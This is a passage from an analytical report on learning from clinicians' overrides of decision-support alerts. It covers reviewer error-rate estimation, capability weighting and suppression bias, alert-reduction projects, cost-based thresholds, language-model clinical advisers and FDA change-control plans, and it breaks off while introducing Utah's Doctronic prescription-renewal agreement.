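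Bail suits this method unusually well because the law gives judges a single, measurable goal. Even in bail decisions, overrides partly reflect other pressures. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, then returned to their usual rate. The judges had about 600 cases each on average, but the estimates were still too noisy to rate individual judges reliably. By comparison, the kidney study had fewer than six overrides per prescriber.

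### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Most organisations have neither random assignment nor a clear outcome to check decisions against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers, if several people judge the same cases. Its example uses five anaesthetists who rated 45 patients' fitness for a general anaesthetic on a four-point scale.

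It would be easy to grade the reviewers if the right answers were known, and easy to work out the likely answers if the reviewers' error rates were known. Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, call this a "chicken-and-egg problem". The way around it is to guess one and improve both in turn. For a set of automated decisions that several people have reviewed, the procedure is:

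1. For each decision, take the share of reviewers who overrode it as a provisional probability that it was wrong.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and calculate each reviewer's detection rate *d* and false-override rate *f*, along with the overall share of wrong decisions *e*.
3. Use these rates and Bayes' rule to recalculate the probability that each decision was wrong.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

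In step 2, a reviewer's detection rate is the sum of the probabilities for the decisions they overrode, divided by the sum for all the decisions they reviewed. If those sums are 18 and 30, for instance, *d* is 60%. In step 3, each reviewer's vote ends up with a weight of

ln[*d* / (1 − *d*)] + ln[(1 − *f*) / *f*]

so someone who overrides right and wrong decisions equally often gets a weight of zero.

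Raykar and colleagues tested a version of this on mammograms with biopsy results, using simulated radiologists. The best one had a sensitivity of 90% (*d* = 0.90) and a specificity of 95% (*f* = 0.05), giving a weight of 5.1. The three novices, only slightly better than chance, had a combined weight of 2.3, so the best radiologist could outvote all three together. With one expert and seven novices, the method separated cancers from harmless lesions with a score of 0.967 (where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), against 0.872 for majority voting. With four real radiologists reading breast MRI scans, the advantage was much smaller, with the method scoring 0.944 and majority voting 0.937.

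One likely reason is that the simulated radiologists made their mistakes independently. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) identifies the method's key assumption as conditional independence, meaning that once the true answer is fixed, one reviewer's response carries no information about another's. Raykar and colleagues admit that this isn't true in general, since nearly every radiologist spots an advanced cancer. It is even less plausible for overrides, because all the reviewers see the same recommendation and automation bias pulls them toward accepting it. If a misleading citation fools four reviewers out of five, the method will tend to treat their agreement as evidence that the system was right and lower its estimate of the fifth reviewer's accuracy.

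The method also needs reviewers who are right more often than chance. Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues (2004) explain in *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* that the model fits the data equally well if the labels are swapped, so that every "wrong" decision becomes "right" and every good reviewer becomes a bad one. The usual fix is to build in a preference for better-than-chance reviewers, as in *Data coding and diagnostic accuracy models*, part of the manual for the statistics package Stan. This is normally reasonable, but if 69% of the bail judges really did worse than a lottery, they were more likely to detain defendants who would have behaved than those who would not, and the method would have labelled right decisions as wrong and wrong ones as right.

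A more basic problem is that override logs usually contain only one response per decision. A single reviewer supplies one observed frequency (the override rate) for three unknowns, *e*, *d* and *f*. Two reviewers supply three frequencies for five unknowns. It takes three reviewers of the same decisions to supply as many frequencies as unknowns, seven of each. To use the method, an organisation would have to give the same sample of decisions to at least three people, preferably without showing them the system's answer.

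Even then, the results can look more certain than they are. One of the 45 patients got four ratings of 3 and three ratings of 4 (one anaesthetist rated everyone three times). Dawid and Skene's estimates put the probability of category 4 at 100%. Swartz and colleagues, who added mild assumptions about how often the anaesthetists erred, put the probability of category 3 at between 60% and 98%. The procedure can also settle on an answer that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so the starting guess matters. People still use it widely, and *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends it for combining labels from several language models with different biases.

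### Five types of override

Singh and colleagues address a harder version of the problem, in which each clinician sees different patients and many clinicians make the same mistake. They work for a company called Altitude and developed their proposal from a single live deployment. The proposal's numbers are illustrative. They say validation is under way but do not report any.

The paper's main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The system recommends starting an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that cuts hospital admissions for heart failure by about a quarter. An experienced internist checks the patient's kidney function and potassium, then accepts. A nurse practitioner two years out of training knows that the guidelines favour the drug but has never started anyone on it, so he refers the patient to a cardiologist. A third clinician accepts out of habit, as she does with 95% of recommendations.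 Counting the responses equally gives two to one for the drug, but only the internist's provides much evidence about whether the recommendation was good.

They sort overrides into five types, according to why the clinician departed from the recommendation:

| Type | Reason for the override | What to update | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The clinician knows something about the patient that the system doesn't | The patient information the system uses | The patient admits to not taking their medication |
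| Judgement | The clinician has the same information and disagrees | The model of which action is better | Potassium is too high to start the drug |
| Workflow | The clinician agrees but lacks time, staff or tools | Nothing; leave the override out of training | No time to counsel the patient until next week |
| Protocol | A local rule takes precedence | The system's information about local rules | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval |
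| Capability | The clinician lacks the skill or confidence to act | The estimate of the clinician's capability | A nurse practitioner has never started the drug |

The list is useful mainly because only judgement overrides are direct evidence that the system prefers the wrong action. After a capability override, the system should instead help the person follow the recommendation. In the example, it would repeat the recommendation to the nurse practitioner with the patient's kidney and potassium results, a note that both are within the safe range, and a dosing schedule. But none of the five types covers broken software, such as the digoxin alert that fired on spoiled blood samples.

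Clinicians don't label their overrides this way, so the system has to infer the type. Singh and colleagues suggest using what the clinician did instead, the clinician's past overrides, what colleagues did with similar recommendations, and any stated reason. Stated reasons are often missing or meaningless, as in the Saudi and American logs. Comparison with colleagues works only if the system can already identify which colleagues are capable. Singh and colleagues propose that the classifier give a probability for each type, but acknowledge that nobody has shown it will settle on stable answers when trained alongside the other models.

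### Weighting clinicians by capability

The proposal builds on the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. Each action gets a hidden value, and the larger the difference between two values, the more likely people are to choose the better action. Singh and colleagues let the value *R* depend on the patient and on the clinic's circumstances, including how it gets paid, since a referral earns money under some contracts and costs money under others. They then add the clinician's capability, κ, which runs from 0 to 1 and is specific to an area such as heart failure. (It has nothing to do with the kappa that measures agreement between reviewers.) The probability that a clinician prefers an alternative *a* to the recommendation *r* is

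σ(β(κ) · [*R*(*a*) − *R*(*r*)]), where β(κ) = β₀ + β₁κ

σ converts any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. β₀ is the weight everyone gets, and β₁ sets how much capability adds to it. Suppose β₀ is 0.5, β₁ is 2, and the better action leads by one unit of value. A clinician with κ = 0.2 would choose the better action 71% of the time, and one with κ = 0.9 would choose it 91% of the time.

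This formula fits the main example badly. Under the formula, low capability brings the choice closer to a coin flip but never makes the worse action more likely than the better one. Nurse practitioners who avoid an unfamiliar drug nearly all err towards referral rather than choosing at random. If 80% of them override a correct recommendation, the formula can't reproduce their behaviour at any value of κ.

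A separate step in training limits the influence of less capable clinicians by weighting each response in proportion to β(κ), so overrides by capable clinicians change the values more. A clinician who modifies a recommendation provides more information than one who rejects it, because a halved dose suggests that the recommendation was nearly right and shows which way to move it.

Nobody knows κ in advance, so Singh and colleagues estimate it together with the values, in a loop like Dawid and Skene's:

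1. Hold the values fixed, and rate each clinician by how well those values predict their responses. Clinicians whose responses fit get a high κ.
2. Hold the ratings fixed, and re-estimate the values with each response weighted by β(κ).
3. Repeat.

Dawid and Skene's method can give a reviewer a negative weight, so an override by someone who is reliably wrong counts as evidence that the system was right. But β(κ) is always positive, so a clinician who always refers when they shouldn't still pulls the system towards referral, only more weakly.

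### Suppression bias

The loop is meant to prevent what Singh and colleagues call suppression bias, in which a system drops a correct but difficult recommendation because many clinicians lack the skill to follow it. In their illustration, 70% of 50 clinicians override the heart drug, and they have a κ of about 0.2. A system that gives all clinicians equal weight will learn that referral is better and stop recommending the drug, so it will get no more overrides that could correct it.

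Singh and colleagues also give illustrative override rates by experience: 15% for experienced internists, 55% for mid-career nurse practitioners and 80% for those early in their careers. They treat the internists' 15% as the measure of the recommendation's quality, and the rise from 15% to 80% as a measure of the skill that less experienced clinicians lack. The pooled rate of 55% would make the recommendation look mediocre.

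Real data with that pattern would be suggestive, and splitting override rates by experience is easy enough that most organisations should probably do it. But the pattern could also arise because the groups see different patients, just as the kidney study's prescribers dealt with different drugs, or because the internists accept too readily. Specialists sometimes override more, as the rheumatologists did with drug–gene alerts.

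Whether the weighting would rescue the recommendation depends on numbers that Singh and colleagues don't give. A simplified vote shows how much. Let 70% of clinicians override with κ = 0.2, and let 30% accept with κ = 0.9 (an invented value, since the proposal says only that these clinicians are highly capable). The minority prevails if

0.3(β₀ + 0.9β₁) > 0.7(β₀ + 0.2β₁)

which simplifies to 0.13β₁ > 0.4β₀, so β₁ has to be more than about 3.1 times β₀. With a smaller ratio, the system drops the drug despite the correction. The required ratio is very sensitive to the inputs:

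| Share overriding | κ of those who override | κ of those who accept | β₁ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 × β₀ |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 3.1 × β₀ |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.7 | 5.7 × β₀ |
| 70% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 40 × β₀ |
| 80% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 30 × β₀ |
| 70% | 0.4 | 0.9 | No value is enough |

The last row fails because each accepting clinician has to count for more than 7/3 as much as each overriding one, and the weights can never differ by more than the ratio of the two κ values, which is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. So a fairly small error in estimating κ could defeat the remedy entirely. (The vote follows the training objective as Singh and colleagues write it, with β(κ) as a weight on each response. If an engineer also put β(κ) inside the prediction formula during training, capability would count twice and the 3.1 would fall to about 0.9.)

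### When the majority grades itself

The vote also depends on already having accurate estimates of who is capable. Singh and colleagues plan to weight all overrides equally for the first four to eight weeks on a new platform. If 70% of clinicians override the drug recommendation during that time, the first set of values will favour referral. The system then rates clinicians by how well those values predict their behaviour. The 70% are predictable and get a high κ, while the internists who correctly prescribe the drug look erratic and get a low κ.

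In the extreme case, the majority gets κ = 1 and the minority κ = 0, with β₁ at 3.1 times β₀. The majority's share of the total weight then rises from 70% to about 91%, and the next round of training favours referral even more strongly. The high β₁, which would have saved the recommendation if the ratings had been correct, now helps to suppress it. Data on other heart failure decisions might correct the internists' ratings, but only if the majority's mistakes there were less uniform.

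Singh and colleagues recognise that the loop is circular, and their main answer is to check it against patients' outcomes. After training, they would test the learned values on held-out cases. If the system's preferred actions are associated with worse outcomes, they would reject the model and start again with stronger assumptions about who is capable.

This check could catch the error in the example if enough patients received each treatment. It also requires knowing what caused the outcomes. If clinicians refer their sickest patients, referral will look harmful even where it was right. If they start the drug mainly in healthier patients, the drug will look better than it is. Singh and colleagues say the check needs methods for separating cause from correlation, but they don't develop any. They also note that records miss outcomes when patients go elsewhere for care or change insurers, and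 that slow decline is harder to see than a hospital admission.

Their other answer is to set the initial κ from credentials, years of experience and specialty. They want these starting values to be loose, so that new data can change them quickly. But a clinician on their platform might generate over 10,000 responses in six months, which would leave a loose starting value with little influence. Firmer starting values would last longer, but then the system's conclusions would depend largely on whether credentials track skill. Among the bail judges, experience and a law degree didn't track skill. Medicine may well be different, since people learn to start a drug safely by doing it. But experienced clinicians can share a bad habit, and extra weight would spread it faster, a risk that Singh and colleagues call amplification bias.

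Measuring capability on cases with known answers would break the circle more directly. About 30 planted errors per clinician would usually be enough to distinguish a detection rate of 90% from one of 60%, though not 90% from 80%. For the heart drug, the test would also have to include correct recommendations that are hard to carry out, because a clinician who is good at spotting bad advice may still refuse good advice they don't feel able to follow.

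## Using overrides to change alerts and thresholds

Most hospitals that change their alerts because of overrides use much simpler methods than the capability weighting Singh and colleagues propose. The simplest is to list the alerts that cause the most trouble and have staff review each one.

### Reviewing the worst offenders by hand

*Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) describes Clickbusters, a competition to improve clinical decision alerts at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The hospital had 419 alerts, which fired 488,425 times a week. Users accepted 1.5% of all alerts and 9.1% of those that interrupted them.

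The competition's organisers ranked alerts by burden, which they defined as total firings plus ten times the number of interruptive alerts that users overrode. Volunteers, most of them clinicians trained to customise the record system, then picked alerts to work on. They read each alert's logic and history, looked at cases where users hadn't accepted it, checked the clinical evidence and talked to the people who received it most. They then proposed a change, tested it and monitored the results.

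In two three-month rounds in 2020, 24 participants reviewed 84 alerts. They switched off 10, modified 42 and left 32 unchanged, more than a third, even though the hospital's users accepted almost no alerts. Weekly alert firings fell by about 71,000, or 15%. Switching off one unnecessary alert about chronic care management accounted for more than half of the drop.

The 71,000 is adjusted because the pandemic and other changes also affected how often alerts fired. If alerts that nobody had modified fired 20% less often, McCoy and colleagues credited the programme with 80% of the drop in the modified ones. This is correct for an alert that someone switched off, but it overstates the programme's effect on one that still fires. For example, suppose a modified alert drops from 100 firings to 60, and would have dropped to 80 without the modification. The modification removed 20 firings, but the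 formula gives 32 (80% of 40).

*Reducing Interruptive Alert Burden Using Quality Improvement Methodology* describes a similar project at Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio. Of nearly 170 interruptive alerts aimed at doctors and other prescribers, 25 caused 90% of the interruptions. The team worked on those 25 and cut weekly interruptions from 7,250 to 4,400 during 2018. It had chosen a target of a 35% cut by consensus because there was little evidence on how many alerts are acceptable. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) still describes the optimal number as unknown.

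Many of the faults had little to do with medicine. One alert had fired several hundred times for a single patient because it would stop only after a nurse completed some documentation, and the doctor couldn't tell this from the screen. Some alerts went to radiologists and pathologists, whom the software classifies as physicians but who often can't take the recommended action.

The Ohio team also checked whether two of the tasks still got done. Few users had accepted a reminder to review the tobacco history of patients aged 13 and over, and the rate of review did not change when the team switched the reminder off. The team also made an alert about signing admission orders less insistent, and the share of orders signed within 24 hours fell slightly. Both changes would have looked like successes if the team had looked only at alert counts.

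More recent projects follow the same pattern. The Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) reports that clinicians at Valley Children's had been spending more than 140 hours a month on alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* reports that 11 of about 1,500 interruptive alerts screened at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of all overrides.

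Eight of those 11 alerts had steady override rates, averaging 95%. An expert panel attributed four of the eight to regulation, such as reminders about discharge planning that the hospital keeps to meet a compliance standard. Three had design problems. For example, nurses overrode a suicide-risk alert 98% of the time. It fired because of a diagnosis such as depression on the patient's long-term problem list, regardless of the reason for admission. The eighth alert reached physicians before a nurse or pharmacist had finished the same task.

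The other three alerts had rising override counts. One of them warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match their infection, and its overrides rose sharply in April 2023. Technical staff found no error in its logic and no recent change to it, but the rise came at about the time Mayo ended its universal masking policy for COVID-19.

### Switching off whatever people override most

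Clickbusters volunteers spent from two to more than 20 hours on their reviews. A hospital could save that time by choosing a cut-off, such as a 95% override rate, and silencing every alert above it. At Mayo, this rule would have silenced the suicide-risk alert, although the panel's complaint was that it fired for the wrong patients. It would have kept the discharge reminders, which nurses overrode 86% of the time.

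Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, tested whether clinicians would support such a rule. They took the 24 alerts that made up 72% of a Dutch hospital's drug-interaction overrides in one month, and asked 18 physicians and 6 pharmacists whether the hospital could safely turn each one off. The 24 respondents did not agree unanimously on any alert, and at most 13 supported turning off the same one.

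People were more likely to want an alert turned off if users overrode it often, so the override counts did contain some information. The disagreement came largely from differences in what people knew and how their departments worked. Respondents often said that an alert was well known, or that staff already monitored the effect. Both can be true on one ward and false on another, so turning the alert off for the whole hospital removes it from people who need it. Van der Sijs and colleagues suggested tailoring alerts to the specialty, or showing them without interrupting the user while the patient's test results stay within limits.

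### Predicting who will accept an alert

A predictive model tailors alerts further. Each time an alert fires, the model estimates how likely the clinician is to accept it for that patient, and the system hides the alerts least likely to be accepted. The best-documented attempts date from 2020 and 2021 and used small, conventional machine-learning models.

Baron, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance*, studied 60,399 alerts from eight Boston-area hospitals. Each alert flagged a laboratory test as a duplicate and advised the clinician to cancel it. Their best model for predicting whether clinicians would accept an alert had an AUC of 0.82, meaning it would score a randomly chosen accepted alert above a randomly chosen overridden one 82% of the time. In a retrospective calculation, using the model would have avoided more than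 1,900 alerts and let through fewer than 200 extra duplicate tests, so about nine in ten of the avoided alerts would not have prevented a duplicate test.

Clinicians were less likely to cancel a duplicate test if the earlier result had been abnormal. That seems sensible, because a doctor may want to know whether a high potassium level is coming down. But in *Effects of automated alerts on unnecessarily repeated serology tests* (2010), which covered tests for past infections, clinicians were more likely to accept the alert when the previous result was positive, presumably because a repeat would tell them little. A model trained on one kind of test could therefore be badly wrong about another.

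Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, used a model of this kind at a large New York hospital system to decide when to hide reminders to offer the shingles vaccine. Clinicians had ordered the vaccine in response to about 5% of these reminders, with individual response rates ranging from 0% to 92%.

The model used each clinician's past responses, specialty and recent workload, along with the patient's characteristics and history. The hospital retrained it every day and hid the lowest-scoring half of the reminders, except at a patient's first primary care visit. In a test on past data, clinicians had ignored 6,475 of the 6,490 reminders in the bottom half.

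For six weeks in early 2019, the team switched the model on and off in alternate weeks. Reminders averaged 3,541 a week with the model on and 6,124 with it off. Vaccine orders averaged 326 a week with it on and 331 with it off. The difference in orders could easily be chance, but with only three weeks of each and so much variation between weeks, a real loss of a tenth of all orders would also fit the data.

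These systems have not become standard practice. The review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) reports that single-site studies have shown the feasibility of alert suppression that learns from individual prescribers.

### Setting a threshold from costs

All these methods treat fewer overrides as an improvement. But whether an alert is worth showing also depends on how bad a miss would be, and decision theory gives an explicit rule for when to show one.

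Let *p* be the probability that a case needs action, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. Count a correct decision as costing nothing. If the system alerts, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)·C_FP. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p*·C_FN. Alerting is cheaper when

(1 − *p*)·C_FP < *p*·C_FN

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

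If a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. The rule requires a calibrated score, meaning that about 6 in 100 cases with a score of 6% need action.

The hypothetical hospital from earlier could cut its alerts from 1,000 to 500 by raising its threshold. The table measures harm in units of one false alarm. We assume for now that doctors override every false alarm and nothing else.

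| | Current threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 850 | 380 |
| Misses | 50 | 80 |
| Override rate | 85% | 76% |
| Total cost if a miss costs 10 | 1,350 | 1,180 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 50 | 3,350 | 4,380 |

The higher threshold gives a better override rate, but it removes 470 false alarms and adds 30 misses, so it is the right choice only if a miss does less harm than about 16 false alarms (470/30). The hospital can't determine from the override log whether that is true.

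The override rate is also an average over all alerts, whereas the decision depends on those near the threshold. Of the 500 alerts that the hospital would lose by raising the threshold, 6% are dangerous, compared with 24% of those it would keep. An analyst with the scores could calculate override rates for narrow score bands, which would help the hospital decide whether to raise the threshold. Deciding whether to lower it is harder, because the hospital would need to know how many dangerous orders lie just below the current threshold, where there have been no alerts to accept or override.

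The burden of interruptive alerts is hard to measure. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a hospital system where 53,106 interruptive alerts a month took up about 71 hours of clinicians' time, or about five seconds per alert. That time alone would be short enough to justify an alert for even a tiny chance of serious harm, but it excludes the disruption to other work. The Ohio project's paper cites a study in which emergency doctors never returned to 19% of interrupted tasks. Repeated false alarms may also make people dismiss the next real one, and the size of that effect depends on how many other alerts the hospital shows.

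### Reading a threshold off clinicians' behaviour

If nobody can agree on the costs, we can instead estimate the threshold clinicians already act on. Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Learning decision thresholds for risk stratification models from aggregate clinician behavior*, did this for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol to prevent heart attacks and strokes. They used records of 4,705 patients at Stanford who had their cholesterol checked between 2009 and 2013 and had no history of heart disease or diabetes. For each patient, they calculated the ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke with a standard formula from 2013 and noted whether a doctor prescribed a statin within 180 days.

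They then fitted a curve for the probability of treatment:

P(treatment) = logistic(b₁ · log(risk) + b₂)

In Singh and colleagues' formula, σ is the logistic function, and b₁ and b₂ are estimated from the data. The curve reaches a 50% treatment rate at a risk of 23.0%, which Patel and colleagues call the majority vote threshold. Their second reference point is a risk of 3.6%, where the curve equals the overall treatment rate of 22.2%. National guidelines use cut-offs of 5%, 7.5% and 20%.

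If doctors were weighing the two errors as in the formula above, a threshold of 23% would mean that failing to treat someone who needs it is about 3 times as bad as treating someone who doesn't. A threshold of 3.6% would make it about 27 times as bad. Patel and colleagues say that only the majority vote threshold has a decision-theoretic meaning, as the point where doctors are indifferent between treating and not treating. Even so, the data show little sign of a threshold. The fitted curve is so gradual that a patient with a 10% risk would have had about a 36% chance of getting a statin. Doctors must have been deciding partly on other grounds, or disagreeing with one another.

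Patel and colleagues mainly recommend the method as a reference point. A hospital that wants to set an alert at 5% risk can see in advance that its doctors treat fewer than half of such patients, and so expect many overrides. It can also monitor changes in thresholds. After 2013, when the formula was public, the thresholds in a new group of 23,291 patients were almost the same, at 3.9% and 23.7%, which could mean that few doctors used it.

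Copying the learned threshold into the software is riskier. Doctors may not know the latest evidence, or may treat some groups of patients worse than others, and the software would then make those habits standard practice. More generally, Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* that a clinical model is of little help if it has learned only what clinicians were about to do anyway.

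The method also needs decisions about patients at every level of risk. The Stanford data had them because doctors decide about every patient, flagged or not. A hospital that tried to fit the same curve to overrides of an existing alert would have data only on patients above the current threshold.

### Is an alert that people will override worth showing?

The shingles and duplicate-test models are both based on the assumption that an alert isn't worth showing if the clinician will probably override it. There is a good argument for this, because an alert helps only if someone acts on it. Even a correct warning interrupts the doctor without preventing anything if the doctor is going to dismiss it.

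The cost formula can take this into account. If *f* is again the false-override rate, showing the alert prevents a miss only with probability 1 − *f*, and the threshold becomes

C_FP / (C_FP + (1 − *f*)·C_FN)

The threshold rises as *f* rises. Consider the 500 alerts that the hypothetical hospital might drop, 30 of which warn of real danger, and suppose that missing a danger does as much harm as 25 false alarms. Showing the alerts produces 470 false alarms. If doctors act on all 30 real warnings, the alerts prevent as much harm as 750 false alarms would cause, so the hospital should keep them. If doctors override half of the real warnings, that figure falls to 375, and the hospital should drop the alerts.

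So the models' prediction that an alert currently does more harm than good can be correct. But the second case still includes 30 dangerous orders, and silencing the alerts does not protect those patients. If the hospital could reduce *f* to 10%, the same alerts would prevent harm worth 675 and be worth showing. Before silencing alerts with a high override rate, the hospital should find out whether the alerts are mostly wrong or people are ignoring good ones.

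Good evidence shows that people ignore good alerts. *Once-per-visit alerts* covers warnings about 18 laboratory tests that a patient normally needs only once per admission, so a second order is almost certainly unnecessary. Clinicians still followed only 54.5% of these warnings. Whether they followed a warning depended on factors such as the type of clinician and how many alerts that person had already seen. A model trained on these responses would learn more about who ignores alerts than about which tests are wasteful.

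An alert's design can also affect whether clinicians follow it. *Applying Clinical Decision Support Design Best Practices* (2021) reports a randomised trial of two alerts that recommended a beta blocker, a commercial one and one that the researchers had redesigned. Clinicians dismissed the commercial alert outright in 42 of 59 cases and never prescribed the drug in response. They dismissed the redesigned alert in 40 of 106 cases and prescribed the drug in 15. The numbers are small, but someone who saw only the commercial alert's log might have concluded that clinicians had no use for the recommendation.

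An alert can be useful even if most people override it. In the study of repeated serology tests, clinicians went ahead with 380 of the 500 hepatitis B tests that the system flagged as redundant, an override rate of 76%. Yet the share of unnecessary repeats, which had been rising before the alert was introduced, fell by 4% and then levelled off. The study compared one department over time, so something else may have contributed. But a rule that silenced alerts overridden more than 75% of the time would have removed this one.

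In the shingles pilot, the clinician's history had the most influence on whether the model hid a reminder. The model could therefore hide the reminder for one patient and show it for another who was the same age and equally due for the vaccine, because the first patient's doctor ignores reminders. Orders held steady largely because those doctors weren't ordering the vaccine anyway. This is decent evidence that hiding the reminders did little additional harm, but it is almost no evidence about whether the patients needed the vaccine. A hospital that cares about vaccination might do better to send those reminders to a nurse.

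Some health systems avoid overrides by not asking the clinician. *Reducing inappropriate infectious disease serology tests through the use of decision support* (2026) compares pop-up alerts with rules that automatically cancel unneeded tests across a Canadian province. Automatic cancellation prevented 5.3% of the targeted orders, compared with 1.4% for pop-ups. Much of the gap is probably due to tests ordered on paper, where no pop-up could appear, so it isn't a fair measure of how many unneeded tests went ahead because clinicians overrode the alerts.

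### Decision support from language models

Drug alerts and risk scores use a few structured fields, such as the medication list. A language model can also read the clinician's notes and comment on the whole visit. In early uses, the models did not advise clinicians during visits. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* (2023) used ChatGPT to suggest improvements to seven alerts that Clickbusters volunteers had already reviewed, and *Why do users override alerts?* (2024) used a language model to summarise the comments that clinicians leave when they override alerts.

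AI Consult advises clinicians during visits but leaves the decisions to them. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, built it using a model from OpenAI, and Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) evaluated it in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The tool checks the record at set points in the visit and shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician may read, or red for a safety concern the clinician must view before continuing.

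The study compared clinicians with and without access to the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the visits and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with access. The tool also ran silently for the other group, so the researchers could see what it would have flagged and what those clinicians did without its prompts.

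Penda's main measure of response was the share of visits "left in red", where the tool's last check still raised a safety concern. This is better than counting clicks, because if a clinician closes the warning and then fixes the prescription, the visit does not end in red, though an ordinary alert log might record an override. Clinicians with the tool left far fewer visits in red than those without it. Over time they also got fewer red warnings on the first check, which suggests that they had started to avoid the mistakes that trigger them. The number of alerts can therefore fall because clinicians have improved, even if the threshold stays the same.

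The measure assumes the model is correct. A clinician who rightly rejects a mistaken red warning is still left in red, so pushing staff to bring the figure to zero would train them to follow the tool even when it is wrong. The physicians' independent reviews are therefore stronger evidence.

With a language model, the threshold may also depend on wording. If the instructions are to return red for "serious" risks, changing "serious" to "possible" could change the rating of thousands of cases. Unlike with a numerical score, nobody can calculate the effect in advance, so anyone who edits the instructions because of overrides, or replaces the underlying model, would need to run the new version on old cases and compare the results.

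### What the studies measured

Few of these projects looked at how patients fared. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* (McCauley, Schroeder and colleagues, 2021) describes one at Mayo that did. The team aimed to halve a common type of oxygen alarm, from 14 to 7 per patient per hour, by adjusting the alarm limits and delays. Throughout, they tracked how much time the babies' oxygen levels spent in the target range.

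| Project | Alerts | Clinicians' actions | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbusters (McCoy and colleagues) | Weekly firings | Alerts accepted | Not measured |
| Nationwide Children's | Weekly interruptions | Tobacco reviews and signed orders | Not measured |
| Duplicate tests (Baron and colleagues) | Alerts avoided, calculated from past data | Extra tests, calculated from past data | Not measured |
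| Shingles reminders (Chen and colleagues) | Weekly reminders | Vaccine orders | Not measured |
| Neonatal alarms (McCauley and colleagues) | Alarms per patient-hour | Not the main aim | Time in target oxygen range |
| AI Consult (Korom and colleagues) | Visits left in red | Diagnostic and treatment errors | Patients' reports of recovery |

In the AI Consult study, patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they felt better afterwards, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the doctor does, so even a real improvement in care would be hard to detect this way. For the same reason, it is hard to show that removing an alert is safe. If an alert prevents one serious injury a year, a six-week pilot will probably find no harm from switching it off.

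### Changing the threshold of a regulated device

A hospital can usually change its own drug-interaction alerts freely. US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, broadly where it advises a professional who can check the reasons for the advice, and ordinary interaction alerts generally qualify. Software that analyses scans or heart signals is generally not exempt, so its manufacturer normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before changing a threshold in a way that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

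A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get permission in advance. The FDA set out what it expects in guidance that it finalised in December 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The plan is part of the original application and has three components:

1. A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the FDA to assess. "Improve the threshold" would be too vague, but a stated range of thresholds might do.
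2. A protocol for making and testing each modification. It covers what data the manufacturer will collect, how it will retrain the model if necessary, what performance the new version must reach, and how it will release the update and tell users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, separately and together, and of how the protocol controls the risks.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use. If a new version doesn't meet the performance criteria, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The manufacturer will usually have to go back to the FDA to change the plan itself.

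Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans, and radiologists override 80% of its alerts. The company's plan allows it to raise the alert threshold if sensitivity stays above 90% on a separate set of test scans. The overrides are a good reason to try a higher threshold. But to show that sensitivity is still above 90%, the company needs scans that experts have checked for strokes whether or not the software raised an alert, and an override log doesn't contain those.

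## Using reviewer agreement to set autonomy levels

Changing a threshold changes how often a system refers decisions to a person. If reviewers nearly always agree with the system, an organisation may go further and let it act without a person's approval. Raising the autonomy level this way is called promotion, and lowering it again is called demotion. In Utah, a company's AI renews prescriptions under a contract that sets out stages of promotion. The state has published the contract, so anyone can work out how much evidence each stage would produce.

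### The Doctronic agreement

Doctronic's system renews prescriptions that a licensed clinician has already written. Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to do this, but its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a rule for one company for a limited time if the agency that regulates the field agrees. The terms are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which, despite its title, the parties signed in October 2025.

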